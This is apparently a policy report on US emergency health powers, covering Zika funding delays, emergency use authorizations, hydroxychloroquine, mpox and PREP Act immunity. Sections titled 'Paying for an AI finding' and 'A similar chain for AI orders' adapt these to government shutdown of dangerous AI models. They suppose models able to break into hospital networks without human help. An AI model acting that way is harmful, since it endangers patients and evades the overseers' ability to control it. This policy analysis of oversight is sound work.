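Current and former HHS officials described to GAO several obstacles to paying for the first days and weeks of four emergencies: H1N1, Zika, Hurricane Maria and mpox. Preparing a funding request to Congress can take two or three months, and the staff who prepare it are also running the response. HHS may move up to 1% of an appropriation to another account, but it usually commits that allowance to other programmes at the start of the year. Needs are also hard to predict. When Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, ASPR expected to treat injuries, but many people also needed dialysis and other routine care because they couldn't travel to hospitals.

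The officials wanted reserves that they could use immediately and for any purpose, and that Congress replenished regularly. They credited the infectious disease fund with helping to contain Ebola in 2021. GAO reported these opinions without testing them, and officials have an interest in money they can spend without waiting for Congress to vote. The dates and dollar amounts from the Zika outbreak are stronger evidence.

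### Zika funding in 2016

The infectious disease reserve did not yet exist in 2016. The table follows the money using Congressional Research Service's *Zika Response Funding*.

| Date in 2016 | Event | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February | President Obama sends Congress a request for emergency money | $1.89 billion |
| 6 April | The administration finds money in existing accounts, mostly for Ebola | $589 million |
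| 18 May | The House passes a bill that takes the full amount from other accounts | $622 million |
| 19 May | The Senate passes a bill that consists almost entirely of new money | $1.1 billion |
| 23 June | The House approves a compromise | $1.1 billion |
| 28 June to 6 September | The Senate fails three times to end debate on the compromise | None |
| 11 August | HHS moves more money from its own accounts for vaccine research | $81 million |
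| 29 September | The President signs the final law | $1.1 billion |

The law came 220 days after the request. By then reported cases in Puerto Rico had been falling for about six weeks.

By May, both chambers had agreed that the government should spend more on Zika, but they disagreed about where the money should come from and who should receive it. The June compromise would have taken $543 million from funds meant for health insurance exchanges in US territories. It would also have made $95 million in grants available only to health departments, hospitals and services that public health plans pay for, which would have excluded Profamilias, a family planning organization in Puerto Rico. These were among the reasons Senate Democrats blocked the compromise, according to *The Status of Funding for Zika* (2016), a brief from the health policy research group KFF. Some members of Congress also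 objected that the administration had not yet committed much of the money it had found in April. The final bill stalled briefly over aid for Flint, Michigan, where the drinking water was contaminated.

The Secretary's declaration for Puerto Rico on 12 August did not end this dispute. Under the law at the time, even if the Public Health Emergency Fund had been full, its money could not have been used before that day. The 2019 change fixed this flaw, but Congress still put no money in the fund.

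### What the delay cost

CDC Director Tom Frieden said the delay in Zika funding had held up vaccine development, better tests, mosquito control and studies of the virus's effects. Toh (2016) reports in *How a Long Delay in Congress Hurt the Effort to Fight Zika* that HHS Secretary Sylvia Burwell said staff had spent critical time seeking money instead of using it. CDC also wanted to produce advice for pregnant women in Puerto Rico but could not find federal money for it, and eventually used private donations.

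Money from other health programmes paid for part of the early response. CDC took $44.25 million from grants that help states and cities prepare for emergencies. KPBS (2016) reported that New York City's health department lost $1.1 million and that an official there expected to cut jobs. NACCHO's *Impact of the Redirection of Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Funding* (2016) describes a survey by health officials' associations. Of the 61 state and other jurisdictions that replied, 88.5% expected to do less planning, training or similar work. These were forecasts from people who wanted the money back. CDC restored it in October, according to the American Hospital Association (2016).

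The response continued despite the delay. CDC committed $273.7 million of redirected money in the 2016 fiscal year. CDC's *Fighting Zika 24/7* lists the agency's achievements in that time, including evidence that Zika causes microcephaly, a birth defect in which a baby's head is unusually small.

Burwell also said the money "would be out the door" if Congress had provided it when asked. GAO's *Zika Supplemental Funding* (2018) gives some reason to doubt this, since HHS agencies had paid out only about 21% of their $932 million by the end of 2017, fifteen months after the law passed. But they had committed nearly all of it by September 2017, and a health department with a signed award can start hiring before the cash arrives. Congress's delay probably did the most harm to vaccines and long studies, which redirected money could start but not sustain.

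### Why Congress keeps the fund empty

The Zika dispute suggests that lawmakers prefer to vote on money for each emergency because this lets them decide which clinics get it and which programmes lose it. If they filled the Public Health Emergency Fund in advance, that choice would pass to the Secretary, who also decides what counts as an emergency.

Lawmakers also have reason to fear misuse. The opioid declaration has been in force since 2017, so if the fund had held a lot of money, the Secretary could have drawn on it that whole time. Congress controls the infectious disease reserve more closely. CDC must notify the appropriations committees before using it, send them a detailed spending plan within 15 days, and update the plan every 90 days. Congress may have been willing to keep money in the reserve because of these conditions and because it is restricted to one kind of threat.

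Budget rules also encourage lawmakers to wait for a crisis before providing money. Money for a reserve normally competes with schools, research and everything else under the annual spending limits, but Congress can exempt money from those limits by calling it an emergency requirement, as it did with the $1.1 billion for Zika. Lawmakers who wait may therefore avoid taking money from things voters want now.

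In 2016, Senator Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican and a doctor, and senators from both parties proposed automatic funding. He said that an outbreak causes panic and Congress then scrambles for money, a cycle he called "inefficient and dangerous", as quoted by Ripon Advance. Under the 2017 version of the bill, summarized in LegiScan's *US SB196*, a declaration would have released money according to a formula based on average emergency spending in earlier years. The formula would have limited the Secretary's discretion over the amount, and officials would have had to report monthly on how they used the money.

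Cassidy's 2021 version covered only infectious disease outbreaks, bioterrorist attacks and disasters, so it would probably have excluded opioids. The only step ProPublica lists after the bill's introduction is referral to a committee.

Supporters of automatic funding have the better argument about the first few weeks of an emergency. Congress has acted faster than it did on Zika, but still too slowly to pay for immediate needs. It approved more than $5 billion for Ebola in December 2014, a month after President Obama's request, and approved money for H1N1 in under two months in 2009. The case for a congressional vote is stronger when the sums reach billions and officials have had time to explain what they need.

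### Paying for an AI finding

The existing health funds would help little in an AI emergency. Even if an attack on hospitals led to a section 319 declaration, the government could draw only on the nearly empty Public Health Emergency Fund, not on the infectious disease reserve.

Acting on an AI finding would take money even if the government only ordered a company to withdraw a model. The government would need evaluators who could test the model and judge the company's evidence. Few people have those skills and many of them work for developers, so officials would have to hire them or sign contracts well before an emergency. The evaluators would also need secure computers, cut off from the internet, to run the model on. If they had to use the developer's machines, the company under investigation would control much of the evidence.

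Incident responders would have to find other copies of the model and repair any networks it had damaged. The largest and least predictable cost might be help for services that relied on the model. A hospital that used it to sort urgent cases would need extra staff or a replacement system the same day. An official with no money for this might hesitate to shut down a dangerous model, or shut it down and leave patients without care.

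An unfunded health emergency mostly means that officials can buy less. An unfunded AI emergency finding could be more dangerous. An official could still sign a shutdown order, which costs the government very little, but might have to base it on the developer's own tests or on guesswork. Lack of money could therefore lead to a mistaken shutdown as easily as to a failure to act.

Congress could fund evaluators and secure computing through an annual budget, since the government would need both before any emergency. It could also set aside a reserve for the first two months of incident response and aid to essential services. A finding of significant potential for an emergency should be enough to open that reserve, so that officials could investigate before deciding on a shutdown. Congress could vote on longer-term aid later, once it knew which services had failed and how much money they needed.

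The reserve would need regular deposits and the same reporting rules as CDC's fund. Congress could fund it with a fee on large AI developers instead of taking money from other programmes. The fee should not depend on how many emergencies officials declare, because that would give them a financial reason to declare more.

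## The chain of findings behind an emergency use authorization

A company may ordinarily sell a drug, medical device or biological product (such as a vaccine) across state lines only after FDA has approved, licensed or cleared it (Congressional Research Service, *Emergency Use Authorization and FDA's Related Authorities*, 2018). Section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act makes an exception for emergencies. One official determines that a threat exists, the HHS Secretary declares that the threat justifies emergency use of a class of products, and FDA then decides whether to authorize each product.

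During the Gulf War of 1990–91, the Defense Department wanted to give troops an unapproved vaccine, and a drug approved for other purposes, in case Iraq used biological weapons or nerve agents. Congress enacted section 564 in November 2003 for military emergencies only, and extended it to domestic and public health emergencies in July 2004.

### Four ways to start

Any one of four determinations can support a declaration.

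| Who determines | What the official must find | Example |
|---|---|---|
| DHS Secretary | A domestic emergency, or a significant potential for one, involving a heightened risk of attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent | Anthrax: FDA authorized mass dispensing of the antibiotic doxycycline in 2011 |
| Defense Secretary | A military emergency, or a significant potential for one, involving a heightened risk of attack on US forces with such an agent, or with another agent that poses an imminently life-threatening and specific risk to them | Combat wounds: FDA authorized freeze-dried plasma in 2018 |
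| HHS Secretary | A public health emergency, or a significant potential for one, that involves such an agent or a disease it may have caused, and that affects national security or the health and security of Americans abroad, or has a significant potential to | COVID-19, mpox |
| DHS Secretary | A material threat to the US population from such an agent, sufficient to affect national security or the health and security of Americans abroad | Ebola: FDA authorized a military laboratory test in August 2014 |

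The HHS route is narrower than section 319. A virus counts as a biological agent even if nobody released it deliberately, but a hurricane does not, so a hurricane that justifies a section 319 declaration cannot start this chain. The HHS route is also the only one in which the same official makes both the determination and the declaration.

Congress widened the military route in 2017 by adding the clause about other life-threatening agents. Officials read "agent" broadly, and the Secretary of War's July 2026 determination covers firearms, projectiles and explosive devices. HHS relied on that determination to declare that circumstances justified emergency use of painkillers for wounded troops. For agents of this kind, FDA may authorize a product only if the Secretary of War requests it.

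Kennedy made that declaration on 31 August, 47 days after the determination, although the deadline for deciding is 45 days. The 45th day was a Saturday, and he may have decided in time and signed the document that Monday. Section 564 sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

### From determination to declaration

The declaration limits which products FDA may consider. Alex Azar, the HHS Secretary in 2020, made one COVID-19 determination and based four declarations on it. He added types of products as hospitals began to run short of equipment and doctors looked for treatments.

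| Date | Step | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 February 2020 | Determination | The new coronavirus |
| 4 February 2020 | Declaration | Diagnostic tests |
| 2 March 2020 | Declaration | Respirators |
| 24 March 2020 | Declaration | Other medical devices, including substitutes for scarce ones |
| 27 March 2020 | Declaration | Drugs and biological products |
| 28 March 2020 | Authorization | Hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine |
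| 15 June 2020 | Revocation | Hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine |
| 23 August 2020 | Authorization | Convalescent plasma, the antibody-rich part of recovered patients' blood |
| 15 March 2023 | Amended determination | Adds a "significant potential" for an emergency |
| August 2025 | Revocation | The remaining emergency authorizations for vaccines |
| 29 June 2026 | Finding that circumstances no longer justify emergency use | All four declarations |
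| 26 December 2026 | Declarations end | Tests, respirators and other devices |
| 29 June 2027 | Declaration ends | Drugs and biological products |

HHS's *Determination of a Public Health Emergency and Declaration That Circumstances Exist* (2020), which Azar signed on 4 February, has two sentences, one for each finding, and gives no case counts or reasons. The later HHS notice in the Federal Register adds that CDC had asked FDA to authorize its test. Section 564 requires the Secretary to publish determinations and declarations but not to explain them.

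Until 2013, a declaration expired after one year unless the Secretary renewed it. It now lasts until the Secretary finds that the circumstances behind it have ended, or until a change in the product's approval status makes it unnecessary. Some declarations have outlasted any obvious need. A 2013 declaration for tests that detect MERS, a coronavirus found mainly in the Middle East, still supports a CDC test that FDA reauthorized in June 2024. In February 2023 the Secretary ended a declaration for tests of enterovirus D68, which causes respiratory illness. According to HHS (2023), one of the authorized tests was by then out of production and all its kits had been destroyed, and CDC had never distributed its own test.

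Congress replaced the yearly renewal with a duty to inform the manufacturer. If an authorization lasts more than a year, the Secretary must explain to the manufacturer in writing what is preventing full approval and what each side should do about it. This helps the manufacturer but does not require the Secretary to reconsider whether the emergency continues.

### What FDA must conclude

FDA may authorize a product only if it reaches all of these conclusions, which the U.S. Code lists:

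1. The agent named in the declaration "can cause a serious or life-threatening disease or condition".
2. It is "reasonable to believe", from all the scientific evidence available, that the product "may be effective" in diagnosing, treating or preventing that condition.
3. It is also reasonable to believe that the product's "known and potential benefits" outweigh its "known and potential risks".
4. There is "no adequate, approved, and available alternative".

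The second condition also covers a product that treats serious harm caused by another countermeasure, such as a vaccine's side effects.

Full approval requires much more evidence than an EUA. For a new drug, a company must show by tests that the drug is safe and provide "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies that it works, which usually means finished clinical trials. For an EUA, FDA must consider trial data "if available", but it can act on laboratory results and small studies if there are no trials. *Assessing COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (Parasidis, Berman and Zettler, 2021) describes this as a lower statutory standard than the ones for approving drugs, devices and vaccines.

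In one respect, an EUA is harder to get and keep than ordinary approval, which does not require a company to show that patients lack another treatment. A company can lose its EUA if a rival's product wins approval and is in sufficient supply.

FDA can also demand stronger evidence than the "may be effective" standard requires. In October 2020 it asked vaccine makers for data from large final-stage trials, with at least two months of follow-up for half the participants. A vaccine goes to millions of healthy people, so even a rare side effect could outweigh a small benefit.

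For an unapproved product, FDA must, as far as circumstances allow, set conditions that:

- tell health workers and patients that FDA has authorized only emergency use, what the known risks and benefits are, and how much remains unknown
- tell patients that they may refuse, what could follow if they do, and what the alternatives are
- provide for monitoring and reporting of harm
- make the manufacturer keep records and give officials access to them

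FDA may also restrict who distributes and administers the product and which patients receive it. It can require companies to collect data on safety and effectiveness. Emergency use does not legally count as a clinical trial, so without this requirement thousands of patients could take a drug without anyone learning whether it worked.

FDA must publish its reasons each time it grants or revokes an authorization. Congress requires a public explanation only at this product stage, where the evidence is most specific.

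### Hydroxychloroquine

FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, two malaria drugs, on 28 March 2020, one day after Azar's declaration for drugs took effect. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the HHS office that pays for the development of countermeasures, had requested the authorization. It covered only supplies from the national stockpile. Doctors could give the drugs to adults and adolescents in hospital with COVID-19 who weighed at least 50 kilograms and could not join a clinical trial.

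In a memo written when it revoked the authorization, FDA (2020) described the evidence it had used to grant it. In laboratory tests, the drugs had acted against the virus at concentrations that seemed achievable with safe doses. A brief report on 100 patients in China described improvement but did not specify the comparison group. A French survey of 20 patients reported lower levels of virus than in a nonrandomized comparison group. FDA thought that lower levels of virus might predict recovery, and doctors already knew the drugs' side effects well. The evidence of benefit was thin, but FDA only had to find it reasonable to believe that the drugs may be effective.

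President Trump said on 19 March that hydroxychloroquine "could be a game changer" and called two days later for its immediate use. Rick Bright, then BARDA's director, later said in a whistleblower complaint that HHS's top lawyer told BARDA on 23 March to make the drugs widely available through an expanded access programme, a separate route for giving patients unapproved drugs. Bright worried about heart problems and about supplies from factories in Pakistan and India that FDA had not inspected. BioPharma Dive, a trade news site, reports that Bright and Janet Woodcock, head of FDA's drug centre, then pushed for an EUA because it could restrict the drugs to hospitals. Pink Sheet's *Woodcock Said To Have Guided Hydroxychloroquine EUA In 'Brokered Compromise'* adds that, according to Bright, FDA Commissioner Stephen Hahn had favoured sending them to pharmacies across the country.

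Bright said he lost his job for resisting the drug. KFF Health News reported that others at HHS disputed this, pointing out that he had signed off on the EUA request. Both accounts could be true, since he may have approved a request for hospital use to prevent something he considered worse. If so, the power to attach conditions limited the damage even though the decision to authorize was a mistake.

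FDA revoked the authorization on 15 June, after 79 days. In a randomized trial of 150 hospital patients, those on hydroxychloroquine had cleared the virus no faster than the others. A much larger trial had found no reduction in deaths, time in hospital or need for a ventilator. FDA was also receiving reports of serious heart problems, and had warned in April against using the drugs outside hospitals and trials.

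One of FDA's reasons came from reexamining the laboratory studies, not from new trials. Its pharmacologists found a flaw in how researchers had applied those studies to patients. The studies measured the concentration of drug needed in the fluid around infected cells, so researchers should have compared it with the free drug in a patient's lungs, not the total amount that built up there. At the authorized doses, the free drug would have been far below the effective level, and a dose high enough to reach that level would have been toxic. FDA could in principle have found this in March if it had taken longer to decide.

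After the revocation, doctors could still prescribe hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 because the drug had FDA approval for malaria, lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. The stockpile's chloroquine was not approved for any use, so distributing it became illegal. Hospitals could finish treating patients who had already started on either drug.

### The mpox vaccine

All three steps can happen in a day. On 9 August 2022, HHS Secretary Xavier Becerra determined that mpox was an emergency or had a significant potential to become one, and declared that this justified emergency use of vaccines. That same day, FDA authorized a new way of giving the Jynneos vaccine.

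Jynneos was already approved for adults as two half-millilitre injections under the skin, four weeks apart. The EUA let health workers get up to five doses from a vial by giving adults one-fifth of that amount between the layers of the skin, where it can provoke a stronger immune reaction. FDA also authorized the full dose for people under 18. Its main evidence for the smaller dose was an earlier trial in which both methods had produced similar immune responses. The trial had not measured protection against mpox, which FDA reasonably inferred from those responses.

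An approved dose of this vaccine existed, but there was not enough of it, which helped to meet the fourth condition. On 7 September Becerra used the August determination again to support a declaration for mpox tests.

The Zika tests of 2016 show the value of acting on a potential emergency. FDA could authorize them months before the section 319 declaration because on 26 February the Secretary had found a "significant potential" for an emergency, according to HHS's *Determination and declaration regarding emergency use of in vitro diagnostic tests* (2016).

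### Ending the COVID-19 declarations

HHS announced the end of the COVID-19 declarations on 30 June 2026. It said that "the circumstances that justified these emergency authorities no longer exist" (Mealey's, *HHS*, 2026). Its main reason was that FDA-approved treatments had become widely available, according to Big Molecule Watch's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026). HHS also said that reliance on emergency products had declined, as Respiratory Therapy reported.

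Section 564 requires enough advance notice before a declaration ends for companies to take back unapproved products if they want them, but it sets no number of days. The Secretary gave two weeks' notice for the enterovirus tests. For COVID-19, the three declarations for devices end after 180 days (Rural Health Information Hub, *Public Inspection*, 2026), and the one for drugs and biological products ends after a year. Manufacturers can apply for ordinary approval during that time.

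FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19)* page lists the antiviral Paxlovid as approved for certain adults but authorized only for emergency use in adolescents. That emergency authorization will lapse on 29 June 2027. After that, a doctor could still prescribe the approved drug off-label to a 15-year-old, as doctors did with hydroxychloroquine, but FDA would no longer authorize it for that age group.

The reason for ending these declarations is clearer than the reason for renewing the opioid emergency. Products can move from emergency use to full approval, which leaves fewer patients in need of the exception. Yet HHS kept the declarations in force for more than three years after the section 319 emergency ended, although the FDA approved Paxlovid for adults in the first month of that period. Section 564 did not require the Secretary to explain the delay.

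### Does dividing the decision prevent mistakes?

The best argument for the chain is that an error in one decision need not spread to the others. A mistaken emergency determination doesn't bring a drug into use unless FDA also authorizes the drug. When hydroxychloroquine failed, FDA revoked its authorization and left those for tests and ventilators in place. The published reasons also let outside scientists see when a decision rests on little evidence.

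But the deciders are less independent than they look, because only the DHS and Defense routes involve a department other than HHS. For COVID-19, CDC requested the first test authorization, ASPR requested one covering devices, and BARDA requested the one for hydroxychloroquine. All three are part of HHS, as is FDA. Azar made the original determination and the four declarations based on it.

FDA's separate role also depends partly on custom. Section 564 gives the power to authorize products to "the Secretary", who has delegated it to FDA's commissioner and could presumably take it back. In August 2020 Senator Ron Johnson told two White House officials that Mark Meadows, the President's chief of staff, planned to ask Azar to "issue whatever approval HHS can issue" for hydroxychloroquine. The Democratic majority of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis published the message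 in an August 2022 report. The majority had a political interest in the subject, but much of its case is based on officials' emails and an interview with Hahn, whom Trump had appointed.

The report describes pressure on FDA over three decisions, with different results. After FDA revoked its authorization of hydroxychloroquine in June, Peter Navarro, a White House trade adviser, and Steven Hatfill, a doctor working with him, wanted the agency to authorize the drug again. Hatfill drafted a new request and arranged for a Detroit hospital group to submit it without mentioning the White House. FDA refused the request in August.

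The second case was convalescent plasma. Officials at the National Institutes of Health had doubted there was enough evidence that it worked, and Trump accused FDA of deliberately delaying treatments. FDA authorized plasma on 23 August 2020, the day before the Republican convention began. Hahn exaggerated the benefit at a White House press conference and later apologized. The timing does not prove that FDA acted for political reasons, since it may have been close to approving the request anyway.

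In the third case, White House officials held up FDA's guidance on vaccines for weeks. The guidance called for two months of follow-up, which made an authorization before the November election impossible. FDA published the advice anyway on 6 October, in an appendix to meeting papers. Later that day, Meadows told Hahn that the White House had cleared the guidance.

Evidence seems to have affected these results more than the number of decision-makers did. In March 2020, FDA officials who doubted hydroxychloroquine could point only to a lack of good trials, which the law did not require. By August they could cite randomized studies in which the drug had failed. The "may be effective" standard gives officials little protection from pressure early in an emergency, when there is little evidence against a product.

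Pressure can also affect a revocation. Kennedy announced in August 2025 that FDA had ended the emergency authorizations for COVID-19 vaccines, which he described as "once used to justify broad mandates", as RAPS reported. FDA's *Revocation of Emergency Use of Three Biological Products* (2025) is the formal notice. The law lets FDA revoke an authorization if the emergency has ended, the product no longer meets the conditions, or other circumstances make revocation appropriate to protect public health or safety. Past mandates fit none of these grounds well. FDA had a better argument available, because it had approved vaccines from the same three companies for people at higher risk. But Pfizer's approval started at age five, so the revocation ended FDA's permission to use its vaccine in younger children.

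Congress could strengthen the chain by giving the power to authorize products directly to FDA's commissioner and by requiring short written reasons for determinations and declarations. A President could still dismiss the commissioner, but a Secretary who wanted to overrule FDA would have to do so openly.

### A similar chain for AI orders

An AI statute could divide the work similarly. An agency with technical staff would first determine that a hazard exists, for instance that some models can break into hospital networks without human help. An official would then declare that this hazard justifies certain kinds of emergency orders. Another official would decide whether to act against a particular model, using evidence about that model, and would publish the reasons.

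The government could make the first finding long before a crisis. DHS had identified Ebola as a material threat in 2006, so when the 2014 outbreak worsened, HHS only had to issue a declaration, and FDA could authorize a test the next day. If the hazard were already on record, officials facing an AI emergency could focus on whether a particular model had the dangerous ability and whether its safeguards worked.

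However, an EUA permits a product, while an AI finding would usually restrict one. If any official in the EUA chain declines to act, the unapproved product stays off the market, but the same refusal in an AI chain would leave the dangerous model running. Each additional official would make a mistaken shutdown less likely but a late one more likely. This is another reason to let one official impose a brief suspension and require the full chain only to extend it.

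The standard of evidence also doesn't work for a power to shut down a product rather than permit one. FDA can accept "may be effective" partly because patients can refuse the product. A rule that allowed a shutdown whenever a model "may be dangerous" would cover almost every frontier model. The condition about alternatives adapts better. The rule could require an official to show that no narrower measure, such as disabling one function or blocking one group of users, would be adequate.

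A manufacturer that wants an EUA gives FDA its data to get permission to sell, but officials would have to make an AI developer hand over its data if it was trying to avoid a shutdown.

Congress could copy the EUA more directly for exceptions to a shutdown. Suppose an order suspended a model that hospitals used to check drug doses. An official could authorize those hospitals to keep using it for that one task, on a machine with no internet connection, until they had a replacement. As a condition, the official could require staff to know about the danger and report any failures. Section 564 already has a comparable rule that lets patients finish a course of treatment after its authorization ends if their doctor finds it necessary.

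## PREP Act declarations and immunity from lawsuits

An EUA lets a company supply an unapproved product, but it does not stop patients from suing if the product injures them. Congress dealt with lawsuits separately in the PREP Act of December 2005, which also created a compensation programme for people seriously injured by countermeasures.

### What the Secretary finds and declares

After finding an emergency or a credible risk of one, the Secretary may publish a declaration recommending the use of certain countermeasures. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 247d–6d*, the declaration must specify for each countermeasure:

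- the disease or threat it is meant for
- the dates when immunity applies
- the people who may receive it
- the places where they may receive it
- whether immunity depends on how they obtain it, for instance through a federal contract

The Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 1* lists four kinds of product that can qualify: products against a pandemic or epidemic, products against a security threat such as anthrax, products with an emergency use authorization (EUA), and approved respirators.

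A declaration can be very narrow. In May 2026 Kennedy issued one for Andes virus, a rodent-borne hantavirus that can also pass between people, after an outbreak on the cruise ship *Hondius*. WHO had reported eight cases and three deaths, and the US government had brought 18 passengers home. HHS's *Notice of Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2026) covers one drug, favipiravir, and recommends it only for people who may have been exposed on the ship and their close contacts. Use had to be voluntary and follow FDA's rules for experimental drugs. The immunity ran until 18 July, with an extra month for returning unused supplies.

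Although Kennedy found only a credible risk of an emergency, the notice is far more informative than the one-sentence documents HHS publishes under section 319. It describes the outbreak, estimates that the disease kills about 38% of patients with severe respiratory symptoms, and explains each term of the declaration.

### What immunity covers

The immunity protects the federal government, manufacturers and their suppliers, distributors, health workers, and the officials and organizations that run vaccination or treatment programmes. It applies to claims for death, injury, fear of injury and property damage, including lost business. In HHS's reading, a patient cannot sue a company for making a vaccine negligently or a doctor for prescribing the wrong dose.

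The Act also overrides conflicting state laws on countermeasures. In August 2020 HHS Secretary Alex Azar used this power to let pharmacists give routine vaccines to children aged 3 to 18 even where state law did not allow it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 2*. A declaration can therefore change who may provide certain medical care, which states normally decide.

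Courts may not review the declaration itself, so an injured person can argue that a claim falls outside it, but not that the Secretary was wrong to find a credible risk.

### The exception for willful misconduct

The only exception to immunity is a federal lawsuit for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. The plaintiff must show that the defendant acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew there was no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit. Recklessness is not enough. The plaintiff needs "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than most civil cases require.

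The procedure is also demanding:

1. The injured person must usually apply to the compensation programme first.
2. The person can sue only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The complaint must include medical records and a sworn statement from a doctor who did not treat the injury.
3. Three judges consider any request to dismiss the case. Until they rule, the plaintiff cannot demand documents from the defendant.
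4. If the case survives, the chief judge assigns it for trial.

Manufacturers and distributors have a further defence when federal health or drug law regulates the conduct at issue. The plaintiff cannot win unless the government has already taken enforcement action over that conduct and obtained a remedy such as a conviction or a recall. The plaintiff therefore needs the government to act against a company whose product it recommended. Health workers have a complete defence if they followed the Secretary's guidance and reported the serious injury within seven days of discovering it.

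Evidence of a wrongful purpose would most likely be in a company's internal records, which the plaintiff cannot demand until the judges decide whether the complaint is detailed enough. Some genuine cases would probably fail for that reason.

### The COVID-19 declaration

Azar issued the COVID-19 declaration on 10 March 2020 and backdated its protection to 4 February, the day he made the first EUA declaration for tests. Backdating assured companies that had started early that they would be no worse off than those that had waited, though it could not encourage work already done. It also took away the right to sue from anyone injured by a covered product in those five weeks.

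HHS has amended the declaration 12 times.

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| April 2020 | Adds respirators that Congress had just made eligible |
| June 2020 | Clarifies that products limiting the harm from COVID-19 qualify |
| August 2020 | Lets pharmacists give routine childhood vaccines |
| December 2020 | Adds telehealth across state lines and private distribution |
| February and March 2021 (three amendments) | Adds more people who may give COVID-19 vaccines, such as dentists, veterinarians and medical students |
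| August 2021 to January 2022 (three amendments) | Widens the power of pharmacy staff to give flu vaccines and COVID-19 treatments |
| May 2023 | Relies on a credible risk of a future emergency and extends protection to December 2024 |
| December 2024 | Extends protection to 31 December 2029 |

The declaration covers flu vaccines on the grounds that a bad flu season could overwhelm hospitals already treating COVID-19 patients. Secretary Xavier Becerra cited continuing outbreaks and the need to develop and stockpile products when he extended it to 2029. He also argued that pharmacies make vaccines easier to get, since nearly 90% of Americans lived within five miles of a pharmacy in 2022. Easier access is a good argument for changing pharmacy law permanently, but it has little to do with an emergency.

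The declaration remained in effect after HHS decided in June 2026 to end the COVID-19 EUA declarations, because a PREP Act declaration does not depend on them, according to ASPR's *Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act*. Kyrylenko (2026) reported on 1 July that the immunity was still in force, in *Kennedy Ends Covid EUA Declarations, but PREP Act Shield Remains*. HHS does not appear to have ended or shortened it since.

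However, the immunity will cover fewer products as the EUAs end. To qualify, a product generally needs FDA approval, an EUA or permission for use in research. An unapproved COVID-19 test that relies on an EUA will therefore lose protection for uses after 26 December 2026, though its maker will remain immune for earlier uses. Approved COVID-19 vaccines and tests keep their protection until the end of 2029. Outside federal agreements, the PREP Act declaration protects approved drugs only while some official's emergency declaration is in force.

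### Court rulings on scope

Courts still decide whether a particular claim falls within the immunity. Many of the early disputes involved nursing homes. Families of residents who died of COVID-19 sued in state courts, and the homes tried to move the cases to federal court. HHS supported the homes' position in an advisory opinion in January 2021. But in *Maglioli v. Alliance HC Holdings* (2021), a federal appeals court sent two such cases back to New Jersey's courts because the Act creates a federal claim only for willful misconduct, and the families had alleged negligence. Other federal appeals courts agreed. These rulings left state courts to decide whether the homes were immune.

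It is harder to tell whether the Act protects people who failed to use a countermeasure. The December 2020 amendment extends immunity to some decisions to withhold a product, such as giving the only available dose of vaccine to a more vulnerable patient. In *Hampton v. California* (2023), a federal appeals court declined to extend the immunity much further. California officials had moved prisoners from a prison with an outbreak to San Quentin, where a prisoner then died of COVID-19. The court let his widow's lawsuit continue because it concerned the transfer and the lack of precautions, not the use of a test or other countermeasure.

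Courts have applied the immunity more readily when someone used a countermeasure wrongly. In 2024 Vermont's Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit by parents after staff at a school clinic vaccinated their six-year-old against their wishes. In *Happel v. Guilford County Board of Education* (2025), a 14-year-old and his mother sued after he was vaccinated without the consent of either. North Carolina's Supreme Court held that the Act barred their battery claim but not their claims under the state constitution. If other courts follow this ruling, people will have a way around the immunity when suing public bodies, though probably not when suing vaccine makers.

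### What injured people receive

People who cannot sue may apply to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, run by the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), an HHS agency. The programme pays unreimbursed medical costs, lost income and death benefits, according to CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program*. It does not pay for pain and suffering or lawyers' fees. A claimant can ask HHS to reconsider a denial but cannot appeal to a court.

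The figures below combine GAO's *COVID-19*, a review of the programme, with HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). They cover all countermeasures since the programme began taking claims in 2009.

| | June 2024 | 1 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims filed | 13,824 | 14,760 |
| Claims decided | 3,483 | 8,004 |
| Claims found eligible | 92 | 149 |
| Claims awaiting a decision | 10,341 | 6,756 |

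By June 2026 the programme had paid 90 claims. Another 45 eligible claimants were waiting for HRSA to calculate their benefits, and 14 others had no expenses that the programme covers. HRSA had denied 7,855 claims, or 98% of those it had decided. For COVID-19 products alone, it had paid 60 of 7,407 decided claims, according to National Daily's *U.S. pays four additional COVID-19 vaccine injury victims, thousands still denied*.

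The programme was not designed to handle this many claims. It received 491 in its first decade and 13,333 in response to the pandemic, according to GAO. HRSA has since worked through much of the backlog, but it found only 57 more claims eligible among the roughly 4,500 it decided between June 2024 and June 2026.

Most payments are small. mctlaw's *February 2025 Data Release Shows the CICP is Failing COVID Vaccine Injury* (2025) calculated an average payment of about $4,000 for COVID-19 claims, excluding the two largest payments. One person with myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, received about $370,000. mctlaw is a law firm that represents injured people and has sued to move COVID-19 vaccine claims to the separate federal programme for routine vaccines. That programme allows three years from the first symptom to file, covers legal fees and compensates people for pain and suffering.

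Hundreds of millions of Americans received COVID-19 vaccines, and some would have fallen ill soon afterwards anyway, so the denial rate does not establish that HRSA wrongly rejected thousands of people. But the rules probably exclude some real injuries, because people must apply within a year of receiving the product, even if they learn only later what caused their illness.

Patients seeking compensation must also show that the product directly caused their injury, using "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence". That is hard to do for a new product. They need far stronger evidence than FDA needs to authorize the same product for emergency use.

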